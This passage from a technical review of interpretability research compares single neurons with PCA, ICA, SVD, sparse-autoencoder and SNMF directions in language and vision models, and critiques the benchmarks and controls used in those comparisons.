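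There were four times as many neurons as singular vectors, but this explains little of the gap between them. If directions separated a concept only by luck and their success followed a bell curve, the best of 4,000 would be about 3.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. With four times as many singular vectors, their 14-point lead over guessing would therefore grow to about 16 points. That might raise their average from 64% to 66%, still well below the 78% average for the neurons' read directions.

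The residual stream has as many singular vectors as coordinates, so comparing these two sets needs no such correction. On average, the coordinates reached 66% and the singular vectors 64%, but the gap was much larger in some places. The coordinates reached 84% to the singular vectors' 67% for plural nouns in the word embeddings, and 82% to 68% for the last token in a word after the attention part of layer 10. Directions chosen by how much the activations vary along them can evidently be worse at detecting a concept than the model's existing coordinates.

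Kearney also ran the test on the output of layer 5's MLP, before the model adds it to the residual stream. Over the same 11 concepts, the read directions averaged 64% and the singular vectors 59%. One would expect a smaller gap here, because a layer's read directions point at features of its input, and later layers read its output.

All the sets did about equally badly on some concepts, such as "third to last token in a sentence". The model may spread such a concept over many directions or barely represent it, and in either case no set of single directions can do well. A near-tie like this therefore doesn't mean neurons and singular vectors are equally good.

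The bigger limitation is that Kearney tested whether some direction detects a given concept, while semantic consistency requires that a given direction respond to one thing. A neuron could detect plural nouns with 90% accuracy and respond just as strongly to something the labels don't cover. The thesis also identifies the model as GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, but its tables stop at layer 11. The tables may cover only the first half of that model, or they may describe GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers.

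### Automated scores on the residual stream

Cunningham and colleagues used automated interpretability scores to compare five kinds of directions in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, where vectors have 512 entries. They scored 150 directions of each kind: coordinates, random directions, PCA, ICA and a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features. The autoencoder's features scored far higher than the rest in the early layers. ICA was the best of the alternatives and matched the autoencoder in layer 4. In the final layer, the autoencoder had almost no advantage.

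Autoencoder features are off for most tokens and PCA directions are not, which may have given the autoencoder an advantage in the comparison. To check this, the researchers limited the number of PCA or ICA directions active on any token to the average number of active autoencoder features. Sparsity explained only a small part of the difference between the methods.

They also varied the size of the autoencoder. Even dictionaries with half as many features as the vector has entries kept their high interpretability scores, though they reconstructed the vectors less accurately. So a small set of directions can be interpretable. At least on the residual stream, PCA's low scores must have more to do with how it picks directions than with how many it picks.

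PCA ranks directions by variance, which seems to be a poor guide to interpretability. Cunningham and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.02 between the variance of an autoencoder feature and its interpretability score. The correlation with skew, which is high when a few tokens activate a feature far more than the rest, was about 0.2, which is still weak. Both figures describe autoencoder features rather than PCA directions, but they fit the idea behind ICA, which looks for directions with unusual distributions.

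The 2023 study may have underestimated ICA. Liu and Han point out that it used a standard implementation, which they found unreliable on language model activations. With a million residual stream vectors from GPT-2 Small, the usual method reached a stable solution in only 2 of 12 layers. After they rescaled the vectors and accepted a solution once 95% of its components had settled, the number rose to 10.

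Liu and Han used this version to run sparse probing on three models, the newest of them Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Sparse probing selects the few directions most closely related to a concept, trains a simple classifier on their scores, and measures its accuracy. ICA was competitive with publicly released sparse autoencoders and consistently better than PCA. Liu and Han conclude that how far a direction's scores depart from a bell curve is a better sign of interpretability than their variance. ICA can return as many components as the vector has entries, so this conclusion is more about how to choose directions than about low rank. The test would also need to be repeated on MLP activations, whose distributions are already far from bell-shaped because of the nonlinearity.

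### Can one use the directions?

Some tests measure what researchers can do with the directions, rather than how well they can explain them. Cunningham and colleagues gave Pythia-410M sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so that the natural next word is "Bob". They also ran each sentence with another name, such as Vanessa, in place of Bob. Then they copied the values of a few directions from the second run into the first and measured how close the first run's output came to the second's. At layer 11 of the residual stream, they had to copy fewer sparse autoencoder features than PCA directions to get equally close. One would expect this if information about a name is spread over many PCA directions, each of which also carries other information.

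In a related test, Liu and Han disturbed directions tied to one concept and checked whether classifiers for other concepts kept working. When they changed only a small or moderate number of directions, ICA did better than the public sparse autoencoders.

Two benchmarks from 2025 seem to give conflicting results for PCA. Barez and colleagues report that in AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, PCA did worse than most other methods, including sparse autoencoders, at both detecting concepts and steering (adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour). In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, PCA could beat sparse autoencoders in some tests of localisation (finding where a model's activations encode a particular piece of information). Simple methods that learn from labelled examples still generally did better than PCA.

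The results are compatible because detecting or steering a concept with one direction requires that direction to match the concept closely, while a localisation method can use several directions together, as long as the space they span contains the information.

Suppose PCA has mixed two single-neuron features into the directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, as it can when their variances are equal. If the features are present in amounts $f_1$ and $f_2$, the scores are

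$$s_1 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad s_2 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

An input with only the first feature and an input with only the second both score 0.71 on the first PCA direction, so that score doesn't distinguish them. The scores on both directions together give the first feature exactly, since $(s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt{2} = f_1$. In this example, PCA would therefore be poor at detecting a feature with one direction but would locate it perfectly with two.

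The choice of inputs probably matters too. Tests of localisation tend to use many versions of one kind of sentence, like the ones about Alice and Bob. When little besides the name changes between sentences, the name accounts for much of the variance, so PCA picks it up. In a broad sample of text, the same information would account for only a tiny part of the variance.

The localisation results are a reason to trust the space that PCA finds, at least on narrow data, but not to expect each direction in it to have a single meaning. Neither benchmark tested whether the top inputs for a direction in an MLP layer share a meaning.

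### Singular vectors of the weights

One can also compute a short list of directions from a layer's weights, without running any text through the model. An SVD of $W_{\text{in}}$ gives the directions of the residual stream to which the layer is most sensitive, and an SVD of $W_{\text{out}}$ gives the directions in which it can write most strongly. To interpret such a direction, researchers multiply it by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 models, the highest-scoring tokens for the leading directions often share a theme, such as politics. Unlike top-activating inputs, these tokens show which words a direction resembles, not which passages activate it. Kearney's results suggest that a direction whose top tokens share a theme can still be poor at detecting a concept in text. The singular vectors of the read weights averaged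 63% at detecting a concept, while the neurons' own read directions, the rows of the same matrix, averaged 78%. As with PCA, near-ties make the choice of directions partly arbitrary, and they are common in weight matrices. One advantage over PCA is that the SVD of $W_{\text{out}}$ also gives directions over neurons, ranked by how much each can change the layer's output, so the leading ones can't be directions that have no effect downstream.

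### PCA on MLP activations

The most direct test of PCA is in *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a summer 2023 post by a member of the project behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper. The test used MLP activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, which has 2,048 neurons per layer, and the paper's scoring procedure. The researchers scored the first 40 to 150 directions of each kind. For PCA, these were the directions with the highest variance, whereas the order of neurons is arbitrary.

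On average, neither PCA nor ICA directions were more interpretable than neurons. However, roughly the first 30 PCA directions tended to be highly interpretable, while later ones were not noticeably better than neurons. A sparse autoencoder with as many features as the layer has neurons produced features that scored higher than neurons, random directions, PCA and ICA.

Whether PCA beats neurons therefore depends on the length of the list. Suppose the first 30 directions average 0.30, and the later ones average 0.15, the same as the neurons. A list of 30 has twice the neurons' score. A list of 150 averages

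$$\frac{30 \times 0.30 + 120 \times 0.15}{150} = 0.18,$$

a lead that could easily disappear in the margin of error, and the full list of 2,048 averages 0.152. For a low-rank list, the result for the first 30 is arguably the more relevant one, and it favours PCA.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers chose the cutoff of 30 after looking at the results, but a fair test would have fixed it beforehand. They also compared against neurons in arbitrary order rather than the 30 neurons with the highest variance, which may also be easier to explain than the average neuron.

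The scoring method may also have flattered the first few directions. It computes a single correlation over strongly activating and random fragments together. Suppose a direction averages 7 in the strong fragments and 1 in the random ones, and its activation varies within every fragment with a standard deviation of 2. A language model that predicts 7 for every token in the strong fragments and 1 for every other token will get a correlation of

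$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.83$$

because the fragment averages lie 3 above and 3 below the overall average. Within any one fragment, the prediction is the same for every token and explains nothing.

*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* found that some coordinates in the residual stream of layer 2 stayed high throughout passages made up mostly of numbers. The description "numeric values, sequences, and lists" was enough to tell those passages from random ones. On the combined score, autoencoder features looked no better than coordinates. When the researchers scored the strong and random fragments separately, the autoencoder features scored higher on both.

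The first PCA directions of an MLP layer are likely to have the same property. Anything that stays constant through a passage, such as whether it is code, a table or ordinary prose, affects every token in it, so it produces a lot of variance. A direction that tracks this has a consistent but coarse meaning, and the combined score would overstate how well it is understood. Separate scores for PCA's first 30 directions would show how much of their lead comes from this overstatement.

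The scores are also fairly noisy. One autoencoder feature in the MLP layer responded to pound, euro and dollar signs. It plainly has one meaning, but GPT-4's explanation mentioned only the dollar sign, and the feature scored 0.38.

ICA's failure to beat neurons in this layer is hard to interpret because Liu and Han later found problems with the standard implementation. The autoencoder's success only partly extended to other MLP layers. Cunningham and colleagues again found many features there that were easier to explain than neurons, but beyond the early layers a large share of the features never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half were active enough to score, so an average over the active features leaves out the part of the dictionary that failed.

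The evidence that PCA's leading directions are more interpretable than neurons thus comes from one ungated layer of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. In the gated layers of current models, a neuron's positive activations may represent one thing and its negative activations another. PCA looks for directions of high variance, and both signs contribute to variance equally, so PCA might combine them in ways that it couldn't in Pythia. Shafran and colleagues have since studied MLP activations in newer models, but they used SNMF rather than PCA.

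Repeating the test on a single layer of a larger model would give only weak evidence, because 30 directions are a small sample. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average is uncertain by about 0.07 either way. Scoring more neurons for comparison wouldn't reduce that uncertainty, but scoring the first 30 directions from each of ten layers would reduce it to about 0.02.

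## Does building directions from additive parts help in language models?

Shafran and colleagues ran the most direct test of factorisation on MLP activations, in a paper posted in 2025 and published at ACL in July 2026. They applied SNMF to GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, all released by 2024. The resulting directions were about as good as sparse autoencoder features at detecting concepts and better at steering the models' output. But the researchers compared them only with other learned directions, not with single neurons.

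### The algorithm

The researchers picked 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a public collection of sparse autoencoder features, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences to illustrate each one. They ran these 200 sentences through a model and recorded one layer's activation vector at every token. At around 20 tokens per sentence, this gives a matrix $X$ with about 4,000 columns, one per token. For Llama, $X$ has 14,336 rows, one per neuron.

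SNMF finds the directions $V$ and the non-negative amounts $C$ as follows:

1. Fill $V$ with random numbers from a bell curve and $C$ with random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Hold $C$ fixed and find the best $V$ by least squares, $V \leftarrow XC^\top (CC^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable.
3. In each direction, keep the 1% of weights that are furthest from zero and set the rest to zero. In Llama, this leaves about 143 neurons per direction. For GPT-2 Small, which has fewer neurons, the researchers kept 5%.
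4. Hold $V$ fixed and multiply each amount in $C$ by its own correction factor:

$$C \leftarrow C \odot \sqrt{\frac{[V^\top X]_+ + [V^\top V]_-\,C}{[V^\top X]_- + [V^\top V]_+\,C}}$$

5. Rescale each direction and its amounts so that their product stays the same, and go back to step 2 until the error stops falling.

In step 4, the multiplication ($\odot$) and division are entry by entry. $[M]_+$ keeps the positive entries of $M$, and $[M]_-$ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries, with all other entries set to zero in each case.

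With a single direction $v$ and an input $a$ that scores positively on it, the correction factor is $\sqrt{(v \cdot a)/((v \cdot v)c)}$. This is the square root of the input's score divided by the score of its current approximation, $cv$. For $v = (1, 1, 0)$ and $a = (2, 2, 0)$, an amount $c$ that starts at 1 goes to 1.41, 1.68 and 1.83, and approaches the correct value of 2. If the input's score is negative, the factor is 0 and so is the new amount. The factor is never negative, so the amounts can't become negative. The starting amounts must be positive because an amount that starts at zero stays at zero.

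Each direction also corresponds to something the layer can write to the residual stream:

$$f = W_{\text{out}}\,v = \sum_i v_i\, w_i$$

This is what the layer would add if its activation vector were exactly $v$. The mapping can expose directions that vary between inputs but have no effect downstream, because their $f$ would be zero. The researchers' equations describe an ungated layer, so in Llama and Gemma, whose layers are gated, the mapping is exact only for activations recorded after the gate is applied.

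### Detecting a concept

To find out what a direction responds to, the researchers took the tokens with the largest values for it in $C$. They gave these tokens and their contexts to GPT-4o-mini and asked for the single most obvious connection. In Llama, the top tokens for one direction were all forms of the word "resonate". The top tokens for another related to implementing or establishing something, and those for a third came from phrases about historical records, such as stone carvings and ancient texts.

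A language model then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five on an unrelated topic. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the direction and any token's activation vector. With $\bar{a}$ for the average over five sentences, the detection score is

$$S = \log \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{fitting}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

A score of 0 means the direction responds equally to both sets, and a score of 1.6 means it responds about five times as strongly to the fitting sentences. With 100 directions per layer, Llama's average scores were 2.99 in layer 0, 1.67 in layer 6, 0.81 in layer 12, 2.35 in layer 18, 1.89 in layer 25 and 0.48 in layer 31.

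Across models and layers, more than 75% of the SNMF directions generally scored above zero, compared with the roughly half that would do so if their descriptions were useless. The scores were similar to or higher than those of the public sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and higher than those of small autoencoders, with 100 features each, that the researchers trained on the same MLP activations. The paper shows these comparisons in charts and gives exact figures only for SNMF.

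The small autoencoders were a weak baseline. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of them in search of good settings, but with so little data the features tended to be active on too many tokens or on none. The public autoencoders learned from far more text, but they may have been at a disadvantage because the test used short sentences written to illustrate a concept. SNMF learned its directions from sentences of the same kind, while the descriptions of the public features came from Neuronpedia and were based on ordinary text.

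Like other automated scores, the detection score doesn't test whether a direction has one meaning. If a direction responds to both cats and cars but GPT-4o-mini describes it as "cats", the direction can still score highly, because no sentence tests its response to cars.

Using a ratio also makes the score favor directions that are nearly perpendicular to unrelated inputs, as directions with few non-zero weights may well be. A direction with average similarities of 0.2 and 0.01 scores 3.0, while one with 0.6 and 0.2 scores only 1.1, although the second separates the two sets by twice as much.

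The high scores in layer 0 may mostly reflect individual words. Shafran and colleagues suggest that activations are easier to decompose there because they have passed through less attention and mix fewer concepts. But Heap and colleagues' experiments suggest that a direction for "resonate" could also appear in a network with random weights, and the instructions to GPT-4o-mini favoured explanations based on the tokens alone. Running SNMF on an untrained model would show whether the high scores depend on training.

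### Steering the model

The second test checks whether a direction affects what the model writes. The researchers gave each model the opening "I think that", added $f$ to the residual stream and let it continue. They tried seven strengths, chosen so that the methods disturbed the model's predictions by equal amounts, and both signs of $f$, because some directions suppress a concept. Eight samples per combination gave 112 continuations for each direction.

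GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, $c$, and from 0 to 2 on how fluent it was, $q$. The combined score is the harmonic mean, $2cq/(c+q)$, which is low if either rating is low. For each direction, the researchers kept the best result over all strengths and signs. They checked 50 ratings against human judgments and found a rank correlation of 0.8.

SNMF beat both kinds of sparse autoencoder in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average representation of sentences without a concept from the average for sentences with it. Here, each average came from 72 sentences.

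The scores were low. In Llama, the average SNMF score ranged from 0.10 in layer 0 to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a maximum of 2. The standard deviation was about as large as the average in most layers, so some directions steered the model well and many barely steered it.

For later layers, the researchers described each direction by the vocabulary tokens that $f$ raises and lowers most, rather than by its top inputs. Adding $f$ promotes the same tokens used in its description, so steering is much more likely to succeed. The same is true of autoencoder features, so the comparison with them is still fair. Difference-in-means, however, was probably at a disadvantage because it had to learn concepts taken from the descriptions of SNMF and autoencoder features. Since the descriptions don't depend on the top inputs, a good steering score in a later layer is no evidence that those inputs share a meaning.

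Shafran and colleagues also varied the starting point and the share of weights they kept. These are the averages for Llama, over six layers for detection and five for steering:

| Weights kept | Starting point | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Random | 1.70 | 0.29 |
| 5% | Random | 1.60 | 0.25 |
| 10% | Random | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 1% | SVD | 1.69 | 0.27 |
| 1% | K-means | 1.65 | 0.29 |

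The starting point made little difference to the average scores, though k-means needed fewer than half as many rounds as a random start. SNMF's constraints leave many equally accurate solutions, so two runs could still return different sets of directions that score equally well. Keeping fewer weights improved steering. Even the 10% version sets nine in ten weights to zero, so the table doesn't show how SNMF performs without the sparsity step.

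### Related directions share neurons

Because each direction uses only a small fraction of the neurons, the researchers could count how many neurons any two of GPT-2's directions for the days of the week share. All seven directions shared a core of neurons that hardly overlapped with those of randomly chosen directions, and each day also had neurons of its own. The Saturday and Sunday directions shared more neurons with each other than with the other five.

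They then amplified groups of these neurons in GPT-2 Large, again after "I think that", and measured how much the logits for the names of the seven days changed. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token.

| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Average change for the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −2.7 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −3.1 |
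| Thursday only | +4.5 | −0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.4 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.3 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −1.2 |

Amplifying the shared core raised the logits for all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. So the core neurons promote days in general, and the other neurons select a particular day. For Tuesday, they do this mostly by suppressing the other days.

Shafran and colleagues take this kind of sharing as an explanation of why one neuron contributes to several concepts. But it also shows that a neuron can belong to several directions without being polysemantic in the sense used here. If a core neuron's top inputs included Mondays, Fridays and Sundays, someone might reasonably conclude that it responds to days of the week, which is a single meaning, though broader than that of any of the seven directions. One would have to look at each core neuron's top inputs to find out whether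 it really has a single meaning like this.

To look for such structure systematically, the researchers factorised the directions themselves, approximating $V$ as $V_1 C_1$ with fewer columns in $V_1$. They did the same to $V_1$, then adjusted all the levels together to reduce the overall error. The levels had 400, 200, 100 and 50 directions. On 200 sentences about dates and times, GPT-2 Small's directions for single days merged into broader ones. One of these was most active on contexts that mention Saturday, Sunday or the word "weekend", and a higher level had a direction for days of the week in general.

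The published trees are hand-picked, but the researchers also ran a larger test on 873 sentences about things and their parts, such as cars and tires. They measured what share of the tokens promoted by the lower-level directions ("children") were also among the 50 tokens that the higher-level direction ("parent") promoted most. The share was 46% for 93 parents in Llama and 37% for 67 parents in Gemma. When they replaced the children with random lower-level directions, it was 5% and 0%. They consider this strong evidence that the hierarchy is a property of the activations and not of SNMF.

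The control is too weak to support that conclusion. The method computes each parent as roughly a weighted combination of lower-level directions, so a parent would promote some of its children's tokens even if the children were unrelated. For example, averaging a direction for Python with one for rain would give a parent that promotes words about both. The researchers took the small overlap between the children's top tokens as a sign that each child specialises in a different part of the parent concept, but unrelated children would also have little overlap. A better control would average random groups of directions and measure how much of each group's vocabulary the average promotes. The weekday experiment is more convincing because it shows that one set of neurons promotes seven words that are clearly related.

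### The missing neuron baseline

The same tests would have been easy to run on neurons. A neuron's cosine similarity with an input is $a_i / \lVert a \rVert$, and its $f$ is $w_i$. One could describe 100 random neurons from each layer, write matching sentences and run both tests. The detection score would need a small change, because dividing by the unrelated average fails for neurons that don't activate on any unrelated sentence.

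Shafran and colleagues also didn't test random directions, PCA or ICA. They left out PCA and ICA because earlier work had found them worse than sparse autoencoders in causal tests. Liu and Han object that nobody had systematically tested ICA directions on language models, either with human annotators or with measures of usefulness. SNMF's lead over sparse autoencoders therefore doesn't show that it would beat PCA on MLP activations, let alone neurons.

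A neuron baseline is even more important because a direction with 143 weights can be almost the same as one neuron. If one neuron has a weight of 3 and the other 142 have weights of 0.1, the direction's cosine similarity with that neuron is 0.93, so its top inputs would be much the same as the neuron's. Reporting the similarity between each direction and its closest neuron would show how often this happens.

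Transcoders are models trained to imitate an MLP layer using a large dictionary of sparse features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many of these features are close to single neurons. One experiment examined each feature's closest neuron together with three others. The other three often seemed relevant to the feature's meaning, but automated scores showed no benefit from including them. Either the extra neurons add little or current scores are too crude to detect what they add, and either would complicate comparing SNMF with neurons.

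Recent evidence also supports the idea behind SNMF, that models reuse neurons in combinations. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) measured which neurons contributed to a model's predictions across millions of prompts, then grouped neurons that repeatedly contributed together. In one case, six neurons and four "always on" neurons largely preserved a prediction after all other MLP neurons in the same six layers were removed. However, this doesn't show how interpretable the individual neurons in a group are.

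Combining neurons can't solve every problem with them, because each neuron contributes its whole write direction. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, from the same laboratory as the SNMF study, splits neurons up instead. Its method, ROTATE, starts from one neuron's weights and searches for nearby directions that strongly affect only a few vocabulary tokens. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71% of the resulting descriptions correctly predicted what would activate the neuron, compared with 49% for the best alternative based on sparse autoencoder features and 25% for random descriptions. If a neuron has several such components, an SNMF direction that includes it will also write the unwanted ones, unless other neurons in the group cancel them.

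### Small samples and few directions

The main SNMF tests used 100 directions for a layer of 14,336 neurons, or 0.7% as many. That is five directions for each of the 20 deliberately chosen concepts. The data were also limited, with about 40 tokens per direction for 100 directions and about ten for 400.

A direction learned from so few examples may seem to represent one concept only because the sample contains nothing else that would activate it. Suppose a group of neurons responds to both ancient inscriptions and computer file formats. If the 200 sentences mention inscriptions but not file formats, the direction will seem to represent only historical records. The test sentences wouldn't reveal the problem, because a language model wrote them to match that description. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a similar illusion in BERT. A simple check would be to score the SNMF directions on a large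 sample of ordinary web text.

Using more directions generally raised the detection scores, but in layer 12 of Gemma it lowered them. Shafran and colleagues suggest that 400 directions may be more than the number of meaningful concepts in that layer, though it may only be more than the number in those 200 sentences. They leave open whether the method works with thousands of directions, which would need a different way of fitting them. In a late 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues, including Shafran and Geva, still described large-scale comparisons with sparse autoencoders as limited. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) did use 100 million activation vectors per model layer in *From Directions to Regions*, but the vectors came from the residual stream, and they used a different method that fits many small low-rank regions.

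### Erasing a concept

In the main follow-up, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) used SNMF to try to remove a model's knowledge of 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter, baseball and uranium. For each concept, they factorised every layer's MLP activations on 300 Wikipedia sentences about it and 300 unrelated ones. They used 100 directions per layer for Gemma-2-2B-it and 200 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

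They kept a direction if its average amount was more than twice as high on tokens found only in the concept's sentences as on tokens found only in the unrelated sentences, and if a language model judged that it matched the concept. One direction that passed this filter for the concept Harry Potter had "Ministry", "Sorting", "Chamber" and "owls" among its top tokens. Another, which responded to the word "that", failed. In Gemma, an average of 28 of the 2,600 directions across its 26 layers passed for each concept when judged by their top inputs. Many of the others may have had clear meanings too, since the filter selects only directions specific to one concept.

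The researchers then removed the chosen directions from the layer's input and output weights, changing only neurons that took part in them. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that the edited models answered correctly. Guessing would give 25%. A good method lowers the first figure for each model without changing the second.

| Method | Gemma: concept | Gemma: similar topics | Llama: concept | Llama: similar topics |
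|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 73 | 89 | 84 | 92 |
| SNMF | 44 | 70 | 44 | 75 |
| CRISP, which uses sparse autoencoders | 33 | 71 | 37 | 77 |
| RMU, which uses neither | 43 | 72 | 23 | 78 |

SNMF did worse than CRISP on every measure in the table, so its advantage over sparse autoencoders in steering did not carry over to erasure. But the table doesn't isolate the quality of the directions, because CRISP fine-tunes the model to suppress the chosen features, while the SNMF version changes the weights directly.

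SNMF did better at keeping the knowledge erased when Suslik and colleagues tried to restore it by training the models on a few paragraphs about the concept. For this comparison, they combined each method with a second edit that removes the concept from the token embeddings. After retraining, Llama answered 35% of the questions correctly with the SNMF version, 47% with RMU and 52% with CRISP. The researchers attribute SNMF's resistance to retraining to editing specific weights instead of fine-tuning the model. Applying the same weight edits to single neurons chosen by the same filter could show whether the SNMF directions themselves contributed.

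## What did comparisons in vision models find?

Researchers compared single units with other directions in image models years before they did so in language models. Early results disagreed about whether single units are special. In the fullest comparison since then, the images that most activated each k-means direction were more consistent than those for single units or for PCA, ICA or NMF directions. But nearly all of this work used convolutional networks, where the "neurons" are channels, and the studies of transformers used the residual stream or the model's final output.

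### Single units and random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the held-out images that scored highest on individual units, then did the same for random directions, which are random weighted combinations of units. They used a network that recognises handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early convolutional network that classifies photographs. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a unit, so they concluded that the units are no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer.

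They reached this conclusion by looking at the images, without ratings or scores. In the digit network, they describe one unit as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" and one random direction as sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". There are only ten digits, and most examples of a digit look alike, so almost any ten top images will share some stroke. A viewer can also easily find a description that fits by joining two features with "or", as both of these do. The random directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues tested in BERT looked consistent for much the same reason. The 2013 result is therefore stronger evidence that top images are a weak test than it is that units and random directions are equally meaningful.

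Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a stricter test. They assembled a large set of images in which each region has labels for its colour, material, object and so on, about 1,200 concepts in all. They then scored each unit of a convolutional layer as follows:

1. Find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
2. Mark the regions $M$ of each image where the unit exceeds it.
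3. Compare these with the regions $L$ that carry the label for a concept, using the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

4. If the best-matching concept has an IoU above 0.04, count the unit as a detector of that concept.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units detect.

The threshold of 0.04 requires little overlap. If a concept covers 0.5% of the total image area, the same as a unit's marked regions, the unit passes when 7.7% of its marked area falls on the concept, which is still about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. People also checked the labels for AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They found 194 of its 256 units interpretable, and for 71% of those they accepted the automatic label as a description of most of the top image patches. They accepted 91% of the labels that other people had written.

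Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of this layer, in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. The 256 new axes detected 80% fewer concepts than the units had. They also tried partial rotations, and the number of detected concepts fell as the rotation increased.

A rotation loses no information, because a later layer can undo it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, confirmed this by retraining AlexNet's upper layers on rotated and unrotated activations, which gave accuracies of 51.7% and 51.9% respectively. It also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects, and both detected significantly fewer concepts after rotation.

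### How both results can hold

Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the very highest activations, while Bau and colleagues looked at the top 0.5% of positions in a large dataset. A direction can look consistent on the narrower test but not on the broader one. In the extended study, for example, the best direction for detecting heads after the rotation had top image patches that looked highly consistent, but it matched the labelled heads less well over the whole dataset.

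A small example shows how this happens. Suppose three units each respond to a different concept. Each concept occurs at 0.5% of positions, the concepts never overlap, and each unit's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 where its concept is present. Every unit then has a perfect IoU of 1. Now take a direction that gives the units weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.8. Only the first concept can score above 0.9, so the top images all show that concept. But it makes up only 40% of the direction's top 0.5% of positions, with 34% from the second concept and 26% from the third. The IoU with the first concept is

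$$\frac{0.405}{1 + 1 - 0.405} \approx 0.25$$

This direction would still pass the 0.04 threshold, but a mixture of 256 units, many of them active at the same positions, could easily fail it.

Bau and colleagues' 80% figure is the drop in the number of different concepts detected, which can be larger than the drop in the number of directions that match a concept. If 100 units detect 100 concepts, and 100 rotated directions together detect only 20 prominent ones, the count falls by 80% even though every direction still matches something. A direction also gets no credit for a concept missing from the labels, and the human raters judged units but not rotated directions.

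Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the units of this layer are special, since their advantage disappears when the axes change but the information stays the same. But it doesn't show that units beat PCA or NMF directions, which are far from random.

### NMF in convolutional networks

NMF suits these networks because ReLU makes their activations non-negative. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) used it to sort the units active in one picture into a few groups. A convolutional layer produces an activation vector at every position in the picture, so one picture gives a matrix large enough to factorise. Each resulting direction is a group of units that tend to be active in the same places, and its strengths at each position form a map of where the group is active. This summarises hundreds of channels in perhaps six maps. But the groups differ for every picture, so they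 don't provide a fixed list of directions to compare with the layer's units. The network was InceptionV1, whose neurons Nick Cammarata re-examined in 2026.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, used NMF to find directions for a whole class of images, such as chain saws:

1. Collect images that the network assigns to the class.
2. Cut them into smaller crops and enlarge each crop to full size.
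3. Record a layer's activations for every crop, averaged over positions.
4. Factorise the resulting matrix with NMF.
5. Show people the crops with the largest amount of each direction.

For chain saws, ResNet50V2 yielded directions for the engine, the blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. Cropping probably helps a lot, because a photograph of someone sawing a tree contains most of these things, while a small crop may contain only one. NMF needs inputs with only one to have a chance of recovering the true parts.

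If a direction was hard to understand, the researchers took the 10% of crops where it was strongest and factorised their activations again in an earlier layer, which split the direction into "sub-concepts". They then tested both the directions and the sub-concepts on people. In the intruder task, participants saw five crops from one class and picked out the one that belonged to a different direction. In the other task, they saw a crop that belonged to both a sub-concept and its parent direction, and chose which group it fitted better.

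| | Guessing | 36 machine learning experts | 37 other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder among crops for a concept | 20% | 70% | 61% |
| Found the intruder among crops for a sub-concept | 20% | 75% | 67% |
| Preferred the sub-concept to its parent | 50% | 76% | 75% |

People found the intruder far more often than they would by guessing, although it came from the same class as the other crops. This is fairly strong evidence that the top inputs of many NMF directions share a recognisable theme. The evidence that sub-concepts are clearer than their parents is weaker. The difference in the intruder task was statistically significant only for non-experts, and the preference for sub-concepts is hard to interpret because a crop usually resembles the members of a narrow group more than those of the broad group that contains it.

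Fel, Picard and colleagues also tested whether the directions helped people predict a classifier's decisions on new images. For a biased classifier that told huskies from wolves, people were right 62% of the time without explanations, 82% with Grad-CAM (a standard kind of heat map) and 94% with CRAFT. Accuracy with CRAFT dropped to 85% without its own heat maps, which show where each concept appears. On a harder task with leaves, CRAFT raised accuracy from 75% to 86%. On a third task, with two species of fox, people did worse with CRAFT (52%) than without explanations (60%), and none of the other methods helped either.

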